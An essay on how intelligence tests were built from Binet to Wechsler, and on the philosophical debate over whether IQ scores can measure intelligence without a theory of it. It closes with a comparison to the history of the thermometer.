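# Measuring intelligence without a theory of intelligence

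## How intelligence tests are made, and what a theory of intelligence would be

An intelligence test is a set of short problems that an examiner gives under fixed instructions and scores by fixed rules. The problems include repeating strings of digits, explaining words, doing arithmetic, and assembling a pattern out of blocks. Psychologists call such a set a test battery and combine the results into one number, the intelligence quotient or IQ. Schools and clinics now use that number mostly to diagnose learning disabilities and identify gifted pupils. In the twentieth century, American officials also used it to select army officers and to decide who belonged in an institution.

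The first successful intelligence test appeared in Paris in 1905. Psychologists still do not agree on what intelligence is, or on what goes on in the mind of a person who solves a problem that another person cannot. They made the tests without this agreement, by trying out questions and keeping the ones that worked.

### Sorting questions by age

This trial and error replaced an approach that began with a theory. Minton (1998), in *Introduction to "New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level"*, recounts that Francis Galton, the English pioneer of research on individual differences, was the first to try to measure intelligence, which he believed depends on sharp senses. Other psychologists tested reaction times, tapping speeds and the ability to tell tones and colours apart. Terman (1916), in *The Measurement of Intelligence*, wrote that they were still disputing their contradictory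 findings when the French psychologist Alfred Binet tested more complex mental processes directly and succeeded.

Binet made his test for a practical purpose, to help a committee in Paris find the schoolchildren who needed special classes. Doctors used words such as "imbecile" and "moron" as diagnoses without agreeing on what they meant. Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon put together thirty small tasks in rough order of difficulty. In the easiest, the child follows a lighted match with the eyes; in a slightly harder one, the child tells a piece of chocolate from a cube of wood. Binet (1905) wrote in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* that the scale "is not a theoretical work". He criticised psychologists who devised tests from theory and never tried them in a school, comparing them to a man who colonises Algeria on the map without taking off his dressing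 gown.

He did have ideas about intelligence, though. He thought its core was judgment and that memory was separate. At the time, he was observing a girl whom he classed as an imbecile even though her memory was far better than his own. This idea influenced his choice of tasks, but he still included some that test memory, because nobody can test the judgment of a child under two.

By 1908 Binet and Simon were sorting the tasks by age, using a procedure that Terman describes. Binet tried out tasks on some 200 normal children between 3 and 15. He dropped a task if the share who passed it hardly rose from younger to older children. He also wanted children already known to be bright to pass more often than dull children of the same age. He assigned each remaining task to the age at which about two thirds to three quarters of children passed it. In the 1911 version, five-year-olds copy a square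 and count four pennies, eight-year-olds count backwards from 20, and adults give three differences between a president and a king. A child who gets as far as the average eight-year-old has a mental age of eight, whatever the child's real age.

Improvement with age is limited evidence that a test item measures intelligence, because shoe size also increases with age, and so does knowledge of the days of the week, which some parents teach early. Most of the evidence comes from comparing bright and dull children of the same age, and for that Binet needed someone's opinion, typically a teacher's, of who was bright.

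Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, then revised the scale for American use. He and his assistants examined about 2,300 people, but for the ages up to 14 he relied almost entirely on some 1,000 children from schools in communities of average social standing. The examiners tested every child who was within two months of a birthday, regardless of grade, and Terman left foreign-born children out of the results. Psychologists call such a group a standardisation sample, and its results determine what counts as average for everyone who takes the test later. Binet's version turned out to be too easy at the youngest ages and too hard at the oldest. Terman estimated that a child who was average at every age would have had an IQ of 110 or 115 on the older scales at five, 100 at nine, and 85 or 90 at fourteen.

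Terman fixed this by moving tasks up or down the scale, or marking them more strictly or leniently, until the median child of each age tested at exactly that age. This took three rounds of rescoring, and only 19 of Binet's 54 tasks stayed where Binet had put them. The average IQ is therefore 100 because Terman adjusted the scale to make it so, not because he discovered something about children.

He also judged each task separately. He divided the children of each age into three groups by their IQ on the whole scale (below 90, 90 to 109, and 110 or more) and kept a task only if the top group passed it decidedly more often than the bottom group. The task of counting thirteen pennies, which critics had attacked, did well, but he threw out a task on resisting suggestion because it did badly. He wrote that any task with a good showing "becomes immune to theoretical criticisms".

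That goes too far, because the rule ensures that the tasks belong together but leaves open what they have in common. If Terman had started with ninety athletic events, the same comparison of high and low scorers would have given him a coherent scale of athletic ability. His scale was a scale of intelligence because of the tasks he chose at the start and whatever evidence he could find outside the scale. The philosopher Gökhan Akbay thinks there was very little outside evidence. In *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, he calls the history of the field "degenerate bootstrapping" because psychologists used tests to correct tests, and then to define what the tests measured, without an independent benchmark. The charge is fair for the selection of questions. Whether it is fair for the scores as a whole depends on how good the outside evidence is.

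### What an IQ of 115 means

Terman computed IQ by dividing mental age by real age and multiplying by 100, so an eight-year-old with a mental age of ten has an IQ of 125. Thurstone (1926), in *The Mental Age Concept*, pointed out that mental age is ambiguous. Testers usually take a mental age of eight to be the average score of eight-year-olds, but it could equally be the score whose holders are eight years old on average. Because age and score are not perfectly correlated, the two definitions can give different scores.

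David Wechsler, chief psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, found a more serious problem. The spread of ratio IQs changed with age, so that, in figures Akbay cites, a child at the same low position relative to others would have an IQ of 76 at age 6, 81 at 10 and 84 at 14. The ratio also worked badly for adults. Mental age stops rising at some point but real age does not, so testers had to cap the age they divided by, and they chose caps from 14 to 18. An adult with a mental age of 15 has an IQ of 107 if the divisor is 14 and 83 if it is 18.

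In the scale he published in 1939 Wechsler gave up the ratio and compared each person with others of the same age. The modern version of the calculation is

IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − M) / S

where x is the person's raw score, M is the average raw score in the age group, and S is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If people in their thirties average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, then a thirty-five-year-old with 60 points has an IQ of 115. The 100 and the 15 are conventions. Wechsler chose them, as a caption in Macmillan's *Deviation IQ Scores on the WAIS* explains, so that the new scores would resemble the old quotients (the WAIS is the adult version of his test).

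An IQ of 115 is thus a position in a reference group, one standard deviation above the average, which on a bell-shaped curve means ahead of about 84 people in 100. A person at 115 does not have 15 per cent more of anything than a person at 100, and if everybody in the reference group had scored ten points higher on the test, their IQs would be the same. Binet recognised this from the start. He wrote that intellectual qualities cannot be laid one on top of another like lengths, and that his scale provided "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", which for practical purposes would do in place of a measure.

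### Where the bell curve comes from

The IQs of the 905 children aged 5 to 14 in Terman's sample formed a nearly symmetrical hump. About 34 per cent lay between 96 and 105, 20 per cent in the ten points below and 23 per cent in the ten points above, with well under one per cent at either extreme. Terman took the shape to be a fact about intelligence, and concluded that no natural dividing line separates the normal child from the "feeble-minded" one or from the genius.

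The shape of the score distribution depends heavily on the questions. If nearly every child can answer nearly every question, most scores are high, with a long tail below; if the questions are very hard, most scores are low. A test with many questions of graded difficulty, most of them neither trivial nor impossible for the group, tends to produce a hump in the middle. The psychologist Quinn McNemar observed in 1942 that test makers could get many different distributions by adjusting difficulty, and that Terman's choice of questions was the main reason his scores were normally distributed. Terman had changed his mind by 1937, when he and Maud Merrill conceded in their revision of the test that intelligence might not follow a normal curve. To find out, they would have needed a scale with equal units, but the only way to make one was to presuppose the curve, which they described as "having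 to assume the answer in advance".

Selection does not fully control the distribution of scores. Akbay notes that the results for Wechsler's 1958 scale still leaned towards the low end, and that Wechsler fitted a normal curve and judged the difference too small to matter in practice. A test maker can also rescale a set of scores into any shape, which keeps people in the same order but changes the distances between them.

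Test makers can adjust group averages in the same way. In 1916 girls scored two or three IQ points above boys at most ages, and Terman thought the difference was probably real. In 1937 he and Merrill removed tasks that were relatively less fair to one sex. If boys and girls have equal average IQs on such a test, that is partly a result of its makers' decisions.

### Reliability and validity

Most of the evidence about tests comes as correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. At 1, people who score higher on one also score higher on the other, in exact proportion. At 0, knowing one score doesn't help in guessing the other. Terman found a correlation of .48 between children's IQs on his test and their teachers' rankings of their intelligence, a clear tendency with plenty of exceptions.

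Correlations between different mental tests are almost always positive. The English psychologist Charles Spearman showed this in 1904 with school performance. Classics and French correlated at .83, and even musical ability and the ability to tell pitches apart, one of the weaker pairs in his table, correlated at .40. In a Scottish sample that took Wechsler's adult battery, correlations between subtests ranged from .14 to .72. This pattern is called the positive manifold. Some of the correlations could have been negative, for example if time spent on Latin had come at the expense of mathematics.

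An intelligence test is reliable if its scores are consistent, so that a child gets about the same IQ a month later or from another examiner. Terman reported nearly identical IQs from children he retested after two to four years. But a test can be reliable without being valid, which means measuring what it is supposed to measure. Shoe size, for example, can be measured very reliably, but it is not a measure of intelligence. Terman confused reliability with validity in 1919, when he cited the agreement between examiners as strong evidence that his scale was valid.

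In discussing a test's validity, psychologists separate what its scores are useful for from what they measure. Criterion validity is how well a score predicts something outside the test, such as school grades. Assessing it requires no view of what intelligence is, but it does require a criterion worth predicting. That was a problem for the early testers. Binet had built his scale because he distrusted the judgments of doctors, parents and teachers, yet Terman checked the scale against teachers' judgments. When Terman investigated disagreements between the two, he found that teachers had mostly compared a child with classmates and overlooked that the child was two years older. This explanation is plausible, and the children's ages supported it, but he counted both the agreements and the disagreements as evidence for the test. Wechsler criticised this way of validating tests but, according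 to Akbay, went on using the same criteria.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the attribute the testers intended. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct because nobody observes it directly. Suppose a school gives arithmetic problems, worded in English, to children who have just arrived from abroad. The scores may predict their marks quite well, because the lessons are in English too, but they are a poor measure of reasoning, because a child can fail for lack of vocabulary. The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955. On Akbay's reading of them, a construct is justified when a theory ties it by regular relations to other constructs and to several different ways of measuring it. The lack of a theory of intelligence therefore makes it hard to establish the construct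 validity of intelligence tests.

### Three things called a theory of intelligence

People who ask whether psychology has a theory of intelligence may be asking about a definition, a structural model or a process theory.

Psychologists have proposed many definitions of intelligence. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, defined it as combining scattered impressions into a meaningful whole. William Stern, another German, called it "general adaptability to new problems and conditions of life". Terman thought that each definition was only partly true, and he was content to go on without a complete one. The American psychologist Edwin Boring suggested in 1923 that, for measurement, intelligence should mean what the tests test. A test maker could not decide from these definitions alone whether copying a diamond belongs in the battery, or how much it should count.

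A structural model is a statistical description of how scores on different tests correlate. It typically contains one or more latent variables, which are unobserved quantities the model uses to account for the scores. If vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at .72, a model can account for this by giving each person a level on one unobserved quantity that raises or lowers both scores. Several structural models, many with a general factor at the top, describe the data well. But they describe how people differ and do not include the steps by which any one person reaches an answer.

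A process theory describes those steps. Binet sketched a small one for a task in which five-year-olds put the two halves of a cut rectangle back together. The child has to keep the target figure in mind, try out combinations to make it, and compare each result with the model. This description is convincing, but a full process theory would also specify how children differ at each step, so that one could predict who will fail, on which version of the puzzle, and with what wrong arrangement. Psychologists have since developed accounts roughly like this for certain kinds of problem, but no account both covers a whole battery of tests and is generally accepted. McNemar was still discussing this gap in 1964, and by then the tests were so useful in practice that few testers felt obliged to close it.

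Critics disagreed from early on. In 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the testers for claiming to measure something they had not defined. A psychologist can use IQ scores to find out where each person stood in their age group, how stable the scores are and what they predict. But claims about intelligence itself need some account of how people arrive at their answers. Examples are the claim that two people with the same score have the same ability, or that a single cause explains why scores on different mental tests correlate positively (the positive manifold). The question is how much we can learn about intelligence from the scores when that account is missing or disputed.

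## The argument that a measure needs a theory, and the replies

In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), one of a series of articles against the testers in *The New Republic*, Lippmann argued that measuring intelligence is different from weighing a schoolchild. To weigh a child, you balance the child against standard pounds, and everybody knows what the result means. Intelligence is, broadly, the capacity to deal with the problems people face, but anyone who tries to specify those problems, or what it means to deal with them successfully, will get lost in "a fog of controversy".

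The tester therefore guesses that life calls for memory, ingenuity and skill at defining things, makes up puzzles that seem to need them, and then sorts the puzzles by age, as Binet did. Lippmann took an example from Terman's scale, in which twelve-year-olds had to define three of the words pity, revenge, charity, envy and justice. A child who explained pity as being sorry for someone passed, but one who answered "mercy" failed. "It's what you get when you go to court" was a correct definition of justice, but "to be honest" was not. Lippmann concluded that nobody knew whether puzzles like these tested intelligence, some aspect of it, or something else.

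A week later, Lippmann, in *The Reliability Of Intelligence Tests* (1922), imagined a committee of sports experts who have to measure athletic ability in an hour. They settle on a sprint, a jump or two, a throw at a bull's-eye, a punching machine, a tackling dummy and some clock golf. Even if champions beat poor athletes at all of these, he wrote, the committee would still have to show that success in the test goes with success in athletics. He also argued that Terman's bell curve proved nothing, since you could get a better one by flipping a coin thirty times for each child and counting the heads.

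Lippmann knew that the tests agreed with one another. The American army had tested recruits with Alpha, for men who could read English, and Beta, for men who could not, and scores on the two correlated at .80. But testers had drawn on a common stock of puzzles, so he thought the agreement might show only that the same people are always good at the kind of puzzles printed in Sunday newspapers.

Testers could meet the demand for evidence of success outside the test, and they have since collected many correlations between test scores and school marks or other outcomes. These correlations show that the scores are related to something that matters, but not what that thing is. Later critics developed this gap into a general argument.

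### The argument in steps

In full, the argument runs like this:

1. A score measures an attribute only if differences in the attribute cause differences in the score.
2. Only a theory of what the attribute is, and of how it affects people's answers, could give anyone reason to believe that this is so.
3. Psychologists have no such theory of intelligence.
4. Therefore nobody has reason to believe that IQ scores measure intelligence.

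The conclusion concerns only our reasons for believing that the scores measure intelligence. Even if the argument is sound, the scores may measure intelligence very well without anyone being able to know that they do.

It seems that a measurement must be caused by the thing it measures. Children's shoe size goes up with their vocabulary, because both increase with age, but nobody would call it a measure of vocabulary, since learning words does not make feet grow. The argument for needing a theory is that one correlation can arise in several ways. If children who do well at block puzzles also get good marks, they may be more intelligent, their parents may buy them puzzles and help with homework, or they may keep calm in front of an examiner, which was one of Lippmann's suspicions. To tell these explanations apart, a psychologist needs some account of how intelligence helps a child solve the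 puzzles.

The philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin made this objection in 1974. Akbay reports that one of their examples was the thermoscope, a forerunner of the thermometer whose readings depended on air pressure as well as temperature. Nobody could separate the two influences without learning something about both. An IQ score may likewise depend on intelligence and on other things, such as schooling or eagerness to please the examiner, and without a theory a psychologist cannot tell how much each contributes.

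The British psychologist Ken Richardson has made the same objection for more than two decades. In *What IQ Tests Test* (2002), he argued that testers do rely on a model, though they rarely state it, in which the mind has one all-purpose capacity for processing information and people differ in its amount, speed and efficiency. But the model is "essentially uncharacterized", which makes it hard to check. He later told Discover magazine that IQ lacks construct validity because there is "little agreed-on theory of what happens on the 'inside'". According to Richardson and Norgate's *Does IQ really predict job performance?* (2015), this lack of theory is why testers have always had to argue for validity indirectly, from correlations with job performance and other things they assume require intelligence.

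Richardson also has a rival explanation of the scores. In *Does IQ measure ability for complex cognition?*, Richardson and Norgate (2014) suggested that cultural, emotional and other non-cognitive influences may account for the differences, so that a low IQ reflects a person's cultural distance from the test rather than a lack of mental strength. That is a claim about causes too, and the lack of a theory of intelligence does not support it. Richardson and Norgate need the same kind of evidence as the testers, such as an account of how cultural distance makes one person worse than another at repeating digits backwards.

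Some of the strongest supporters of IQ testing have accepted that it lacks a theory. Hans Eysenck, a British psychologist who defended IQ testing throughout his career, called it extremely successful in practice but "a technology without a sufficient scientific basis" in *Clever measures* (1995). He added that he had been pointing this out for more than forty years, and that most psychologists had failed to notice because the technology worked so well.

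Eysenck hoped to find the missing basis in the brain. He reported that people with high IQs press a button in response to lights more quickly and, above all, more consistently, and that they need less time to see which of two lines is longer. He put the combined correlation of these two measures with IQ at around .70 but gave no source for the figure. He suspected that some people's neurons make more errors in passing on signals, which would make those people slower and more erratic. If worked out, this idea would be the kind of theory required, because it would identify an underlying property and explain how it causes people's answers. It might even yield a scale with a true zero, which IQ lacks.

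He expected many surprises in the next dozen years, and later results have mostly complicated the picture. Akbay recounts that brain scans in 1988 found less activity in high scorers while they solved puzzles, as if their brains were more efficient. In a later study with harder tasks, high scorers showed more activity in the brain networks that handled the tasks. People with the same IQ can also differ in brain size, cortical thickness and patterns of brain activity. No theory of how these differences lead to right and wrong answers is generally accepted.

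### Intelligence as what the tests test

Edwin Boring offered the best-known way around the argument in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, published in *The New Republic* in 1923, the year after Lippmann's first articles. He started from a few observations. People differ widely in their scores and cannot change them much, however hard they try. A second test puts them in roughly the same order as the first. Children improve until about fourteen and tend to keep their rank as they do. Boring concluded that measurable intelligence is simply what the tests test, "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He would have preferred a technical term, because the ordinary word means so much more, but he thought it was too late to introduce one.

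If intelligence is defined as what the tests test, as Boring proposed, the argument does not apply, because there is nothing beyond the scores that they could fail to measure. But this definition has consequences that are hard to accept. It implies that Binet's scale had no faults for Terman to correct, and that Terman only wrote a test of something else. It also implies that a child who obtains the questions and learns the answers becomes more intelligent, and that the Army Alpha and Beta tests measure two different intelligences, unless somebody can say what they have in common.

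Boring departed from his own definition when he explained what tests have in common. He said that each test calls on both intelligence and a special ability such as arithmetic, and that the special abilities should cancel out in the total of a whole battery, leaving intelligence as the "common factor". That is a hypothesis about why the tests correlate. He also misinterpreted the size of correlations, taking one of .60 to mean that an ability is 60 per cent intelligence. The usual calculation squares the correlation and gives 36 per cent, which is a share of the differences between people, not of the ability itself.

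He then compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work an engine can do in a given time. To critics who thought the tests unfair to slow and careful people, he answered that such people have less power and must go up the hill in low gear. He knew of competent army surgeons with low scores, and inferred that they had become competent relatively late. But a test score does not show when a surgeon learned surgery. By the end of the article he called intelligence "largely predetermined" at age five.

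Block and Dworkin, whom Akbay quotes, wrote that testers who argue in this way want to "have their cake and eat it too". These testers use the narrow definition when someone asks for proof and the ordinary meaning when they draw conclusions. Block later added in *Fictionalism, Functionalism and Factor Analysis* (1976) that the definition does not avoid the original question, because we can still ask whether people who define the word this way are talking about the same quantity as everybody else.

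Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, defend Boring's definition if the general factor turns out to be only an index computed from test scores, like a share index. But they doubt that computing such an index counts as measurement.

### Existence and causation

The opposite response is to accept that measurement requires a cause and to define validity by that alone. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results.

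On this view, a test can be valid without anybody knowing it. Binet's scale either picked up differences in intelligence in 1905 or it did not, whatever theory he had, just as merchants could weigh grain correctly before Newton. The missing theory is a reason to be less confident in the test, but it does not make the test invalid. Confidence is harder to earn, however, because Borsboom and colleagues think that the correlations researchers have relied on, between the score and other attributes such as success at school, are irrelevant. They think researchers should instead study the processes by which the attribute affects the score, which for intelligence means finding a process theory.

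The requirement that the attribute exist also raises a problem. Researchers have to say which attribute they mean by intelligence before they can ask whether it causes the differences in scores. If the word covers several abilities that tend to go together, the tests are not valid for intelligence, however well they predict. Psychologists also have no model of successful measurement elsewhere in their field to copy. Borsboom remarked in his 2009 book chapter *The concept of validity* that whenever a psychologist names an area where psychological measurement has succeeded, somebody immediately disputes it.

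The claim that only a theory can provide evidence of a cause is too strong, though. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain some seventy years before anyone worked out how, because they could give it to some patients and not to others. Psychologists can't vary intelligence in this way, but they can change other things, such as the amount of coaching or the examiner, and see how the scores change. If coaching improves a child's schoolwork as well as the score, it has probably changed something that the test is supposed to measure. If it improves only the score, the score depends partly on knowing how to take the test.

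### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, recommended experiments like these as part of a larger job. They held that a scientist makes clear what something is by setting out the laws in which it occurs, and they called the system of laws a nomological network. The laws can connect observations with one another, constructs with observations, or constructs with one another. A construct has no place in science unless at least some of its laws involve observations.

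They illustrated this with an invented test, X, which correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X may measure proneness to anxiety, but it may also measure academic ambition, so the investigator collects more evidence. Scores on X correlate with how tense students seem to their friends (.45) and with how much painful electric shocks disturb their thinking (.55). Among four groups of people, those with a diagnosed anxiety state score highest. X has almost no correlation with social class or career plans, although it should correlate with both if it measured ambition. Together, these findings make anxiety much the better interpretation, although no single correlation established it.

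This answers part of the argument, because a theory can start small and grow along with the test. Cronbach and Meehl conceded that a new construct needs little or no theory in the usual sense. In their example, an investigator studying intelligence tries out seven tests: vocabulary, arithmetic, general information, finding similarities, reaction time, dividing a line in half, and feeling whether one or two points are touching the skin. The first four correlate with each other, and the other three correlate with nothing. He decides that intelligence is skill with words, which seems right because people with low scores also express themselves badly and fall for bad arguments. Then he tries a block puzzle with instructions in mime, finds that it correlates closely with the four verbal tests, and has to reconsider what intelligence is.

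Without any account of how people solve the problems, he has learned which tests belong together and that skill with words cannot be the whole reason. He still doesn't know what the reason is. Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged that as long as many strands of the network are missing, the definition of a construct remains "disturbingly loose".

They also argued that psychologists can validate a test for one another only if they accept much the same network. If one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Intelligence testers have trouble meeting this condition. They agree mostly on laws that connect observations, such as scores with age or with school marks. They agree on hardly any laws that connect intelligence itself to the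 answers, which a theory of intelligence would have to supply. By 1980 Cronbach was complaining that the typical validation report was a jumble of correlations with no argument connecting them.

### Going round in a circle

Cronbach and Meehl thought testers could start with a bad criterion and end up trusting the test more than the criterion, as physicists came to trust the thermometer over the sense of touch. Binet's scale won acceptance because it agreed with teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 but three teachers complained of his stupidity, psychologists believed the IQ and looked for whatever had held back his schoolwork or misled his teachers. Cronbach and Meehl described the change in physics as lifting ourselves by our bootstraps "in a legitimate and fruitful way" and thought the change in testing was similar.

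Akbay accepts that every new science has to correct one poor measure with another. He calls intelligence testing "degenerate bootstrapping" because, he argues, the testers never got any further.

Akbay takes his examples from definitions, measurements and theories. People had generally been considered feeble-minded if they could not manage in ordinary society. In 1916 Terman found this standard too dependent on time and place, and replaced it with a test score, an adult mental age of 11 or an IQ of about 68. He supported the new cutoff with evidence that skilled professionals mostly scored above it and that unskilled workers fell below it more often. When he and Merrill revised the scale in 1937, they judged the new version by its agreement with the old one. Akbay quotes Richardson, who called test construction "a reformatting exercise" because it turns teachers' rankings of children into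 rankings by score.

Changes in theory had little effect on the tests. In 1941 Wechsler thought of intelligence as a kind of biological energy, but by 1958 he regarded energy as only a metaphor. Over that period, the most popular scales, including his, kept nearly the same content. Later, the psychologist Alan Kaufman built a battery on two theories of how the brain processes information. Critics objected that it did not measure the abilities in the leading structural model, which psychologists had derived from correlations between older tests.

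The charge of circularity fits some of the evidence better than the rest. Akbay discounts school marks because exams and intelligence tests have similar contents, and occupational status because it depends on education. He is right that neither correlation proves that the tests measure intelligence. But the correlation with school marks is not circular, because the testers did not award the marks and the correlation could have come out near zero, as it did in the first experiments with reaction time (which Eysenck thought were badly done). It would be circular if a school put children with high IQs into better classes and then cited their good results in support of the test.

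The button-pressing results that impressed Eysenck are also a problem for Akbay, because schools don't teach button-pressing. He objects that researchers decide what such measures mean by how well they match IQ. They have, but a correlation between performance on two such different tasks still needs an explanation.

Akbay's argument is strongest on the theories. If a psychologist finds that four tests correlate, sees that they all involve words, and calls what they share "verbal ability", the name adds nothing to what the psychologist already knew from reading the questions.

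### Validity before existence

In 2023 the philosopher Kino Zhao proposed that judging a test's validity should begin with whether the test works. Most theorists suppose instead that an attribute exists and that a test is valid because it captures that attribute. For example, a company might survey its customers to find out whether a change in service will raise their satisfaction, and with it profits. On Zhao's view, if profits rise as the survey's designers promised, the survey was valid for that purpose, and nobody had to show that each customer has a definite amount of satisfaction. Once psychologists have several tests that work, they may want a theory to explain why. If the theory is successful enough, they can then argue that the attributes it describes exist.

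Zhao's main reason is that people who measure things often shape them too. To count a country's population, officials must decide whether to include tourists, soldiers and people with two homes. Courts and legislators came to regard housework as labour after a long political struggle, not because someone found an error in the figures. German foresters planted new forests in a way that made the trees easier to count. Terman and Merrill did something similar with intelligence when they dropped tasks that favoured one sex.

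Most testers could accept Zhao's proposal, because the official American standards for testing already treat validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Under the proposal, a school psychologist could call an IQ test valid for finding children who will need extra help without settling whether intelligence exists. The psychologist could not say, however, that these children need help because they lack intelligence. The word "valid" could also mislead parents, who will naturally take it to mean that the test measures intelligence, when on Zhao's definition the psychologist has not shown that.

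### Ranking, predicting and explaining

If validity depends on use, then so may the need for a theory. Someone who wants only to rank people by their scores can ignore the argument, because the scores are the ranking. Usually, though, people want a ranking by intelligence, and different tests give different rankings. Take the correlation of .80 between Alpha and Beta, and suppose that both tests use the IQ scale and have bell-shaped scores. People who get 115 on one will average

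100 + .80 × 15 = 112

on the other, and their scores will spread around 112 with a standard deviation of

15 × √(1 − .80²) = 9.

About one in twenty of them will therefore score below 94 or above 130. Some of this variation is luck, but some arises because the tests have different content. To judge which test ranks people more accurately, a psychologist needs a view of what the tests should measure.

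A rough ranking requires much less, only that more intelligence generally leads to more right answers, by whatever route. When tests as different as verbal ones and ones using blocks rank people similarly, that is some reason to believe that a person with an IQ of 130 has more of whatever the tests share than a person with an IQ of 70. It is hardly any reason to believe the same of two people with IQs of 110 and 105. Lippmann noted that some people do better than usual in an examination room and others do much worse, and that these differences may average out over a large group but not for any one person.

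A test score can predict an outcome even if intelligence does not cause anything. Cronbach and Meehl observed that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the score on the block test predicts something the employer does care about. Similarly, shoe size predicts vocabulary fairly well in a school with children of all ages, because older children tend to have bigger feet and know more words.

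But the shoe example also shows when a theory becomes useful. Someone who understands that age explains the correlation will expect the prediction to fail in a class of ten-year-olds, or among adults, while someone who knows only the correlation will not find this out until the prediction fails. Cronbach and Meehl thought that counsellors are constantly in this position, because clients ask them about situations for which nobody has correlated the test with anything. The test itself can also change the conditions. The education researcher Lorrie Shepard described a case in which students who hope to enter medical school drop the humanities for science courses to raise their admission scores, and the admission test becomes worse at identifying good medical students. Researchers can find out how well IQ predicts, and for whom, by collecting results.

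The argument is strongest when test scores are used to explain something. Suppose a teacher says that Anna gets better marks than Ben because she is more intelligent, and cites their IQs. If intelligence is what the tests test, the teacher has said that Anna does better at school because she does better on tests, which is hardly an explanation. If intelligence is something that causes the scores, the teacher is claiming that it also caused the difference in marks. But better schooling, more help at home or steadier nerves could have produced the same marks and IQs. Ruling these out requires experiments that change the suspected causes, or an account of how intelligence leads to the answers. Lippmann had even broader claims in mind when he wrote that the doubts about the tests should stop anyone using them for "large generalization about the quality of human beings".

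Whether psychologists lack a theory depends on what they want to explain. If they have a process theory for one kind of puzzle, they may be able to explain why Anna solved it and Ben could not, perhaps because he lost track of one of its rules. They cannot yet explain a difference in IQ this way, since IQ is a score on a whole battery of tests.

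## What the thermometer shows about measuring before there is a theory

Supporters of IQ tests can point to the thermometer as a precedent for measuring something before anyone can explain it. People used thermometers for about two hundred years before physicists had a sound theory of heat. For much of that time, many leading scientists thought heat was a substance, caloric, that flowed from hot things into cold ones, but their thermometers still worked. Perhaps psychologists can likewise measure intelligence before they can explain it.

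Whether the precedent helps depends on how scientists came to trust their thermometers. The philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructed that history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* summarises the book, and NYU's lecture notes, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, go through its arguments and tables.

### From the hand to the boiling point

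People first judged heat by touch, which can mislead them. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. In the early seventeenth century, inventors built thermoscopes, glass instruments in which trapped air expanded as it warmed and moved a column of liquid. A thermoscope shows which of two things is hotter, but not by how much. It was still better than touch, because the liquid settled at the same height in lukewarm water whether the instrument had been in hot or cold water before.

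The liquid in an air thermometer also moved with the weather, because the atmosphere pressed on it. Galileo, one of several men credited with inventing the instrument, did not know this, according to physics lectures from the University of Virginia. His pupil Torricelli discovered air pressure soon after Galileo's death, and in the 1640s Blaise Pascal pointed out that it made air thermometers unreliable. By the middle of the century, makers were sealing liquid inside the glass, which kept the atmosphere out.

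To put numbers on a temperature scale, scientists needed a temperature that anyone could reproduce, and boiling water seemed the obvious choice. But the boiling points marked on even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, so in 1776 the Royal Society in London appointed a committee to investigate. Air pressure caused some of the variation, but the reading also seemed to depend on whether the water boiled gently or violently. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, suspected that bubbles of dissolved air were affecting the reading. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water almost constantly to get the air out. The airless water stayed liquid up to 112.2°C and then boiled explosively.

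Purified water was therefore a worse standard than ordinary water, which contains air and usually sits in a slightly dirty or rough vessel. The English chemist Henry Cavendish advised exposing the thermometer only to the steam, which was a good indicator of the common boiling point, according to the NYU notes. Chang comments that if good fixed points do not occur naturally, "they must be manufactured".

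People did not need a numerical scale to test whether steam has a constant temperature. If a thermoscope returns to the same mark whenever someone puts it in steam at normal pressure, either the steam's temperature is constant or its changes happen to cancel the instrument's errors every time. If thermoscopes that are built differently all do the same, the second explanation becomes very unlikely.

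### Which liquid is right?

With two fixed points, freezing and boiling, a maker can divide the tube between them into a hundred equal parts. But thermometers filled with different liquids, all correct at 0 and 100, disagree in between. Chang gives these readings:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three liquids put the temperatures in the same order but give different distances between them. The rises from 25 to 50 and from 50 to 75 degrees on the mercury thermometer are equal, but on the water thermometer they are 21 and 31 degrees.

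To choose between them, you would have to know which liquid expands evenly as the temperature rises. To find that out, you would have to measure the temperature, and for that you need a thermometer you already trust. In general terms, scientists want to know a quantity X that they cannot observe, such as temperature, and infer it from a quantity Y that they can, such as the length of a column of mercury. They need the function f in

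X = f(Y)

but they cannot find f by experiment, because they would need pairs of values of X and Y, and they have only Y. Philosophers call this the coordination problem.

When mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree, one response is to say that neither is wrong because they measure different quantities, just as Boring's definition would make Army Alpha and Beta tests of two different intelligences. Another is to pick one liquid as the standard by convention, perhaps the one that makes the laws of physics simplest.

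De Luc tried to find the real temperature by mixing water. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should give a mixture exactly halfway between them, and that other proportions should give other temperatures. On his scale, which had 80 degrees between the fixed points, mercury read 38.6 in a mixture that should have been at 40. Olive oil read 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury came closest, and De Luc exclaimed that nature had certainly given it to us for making thermometers.

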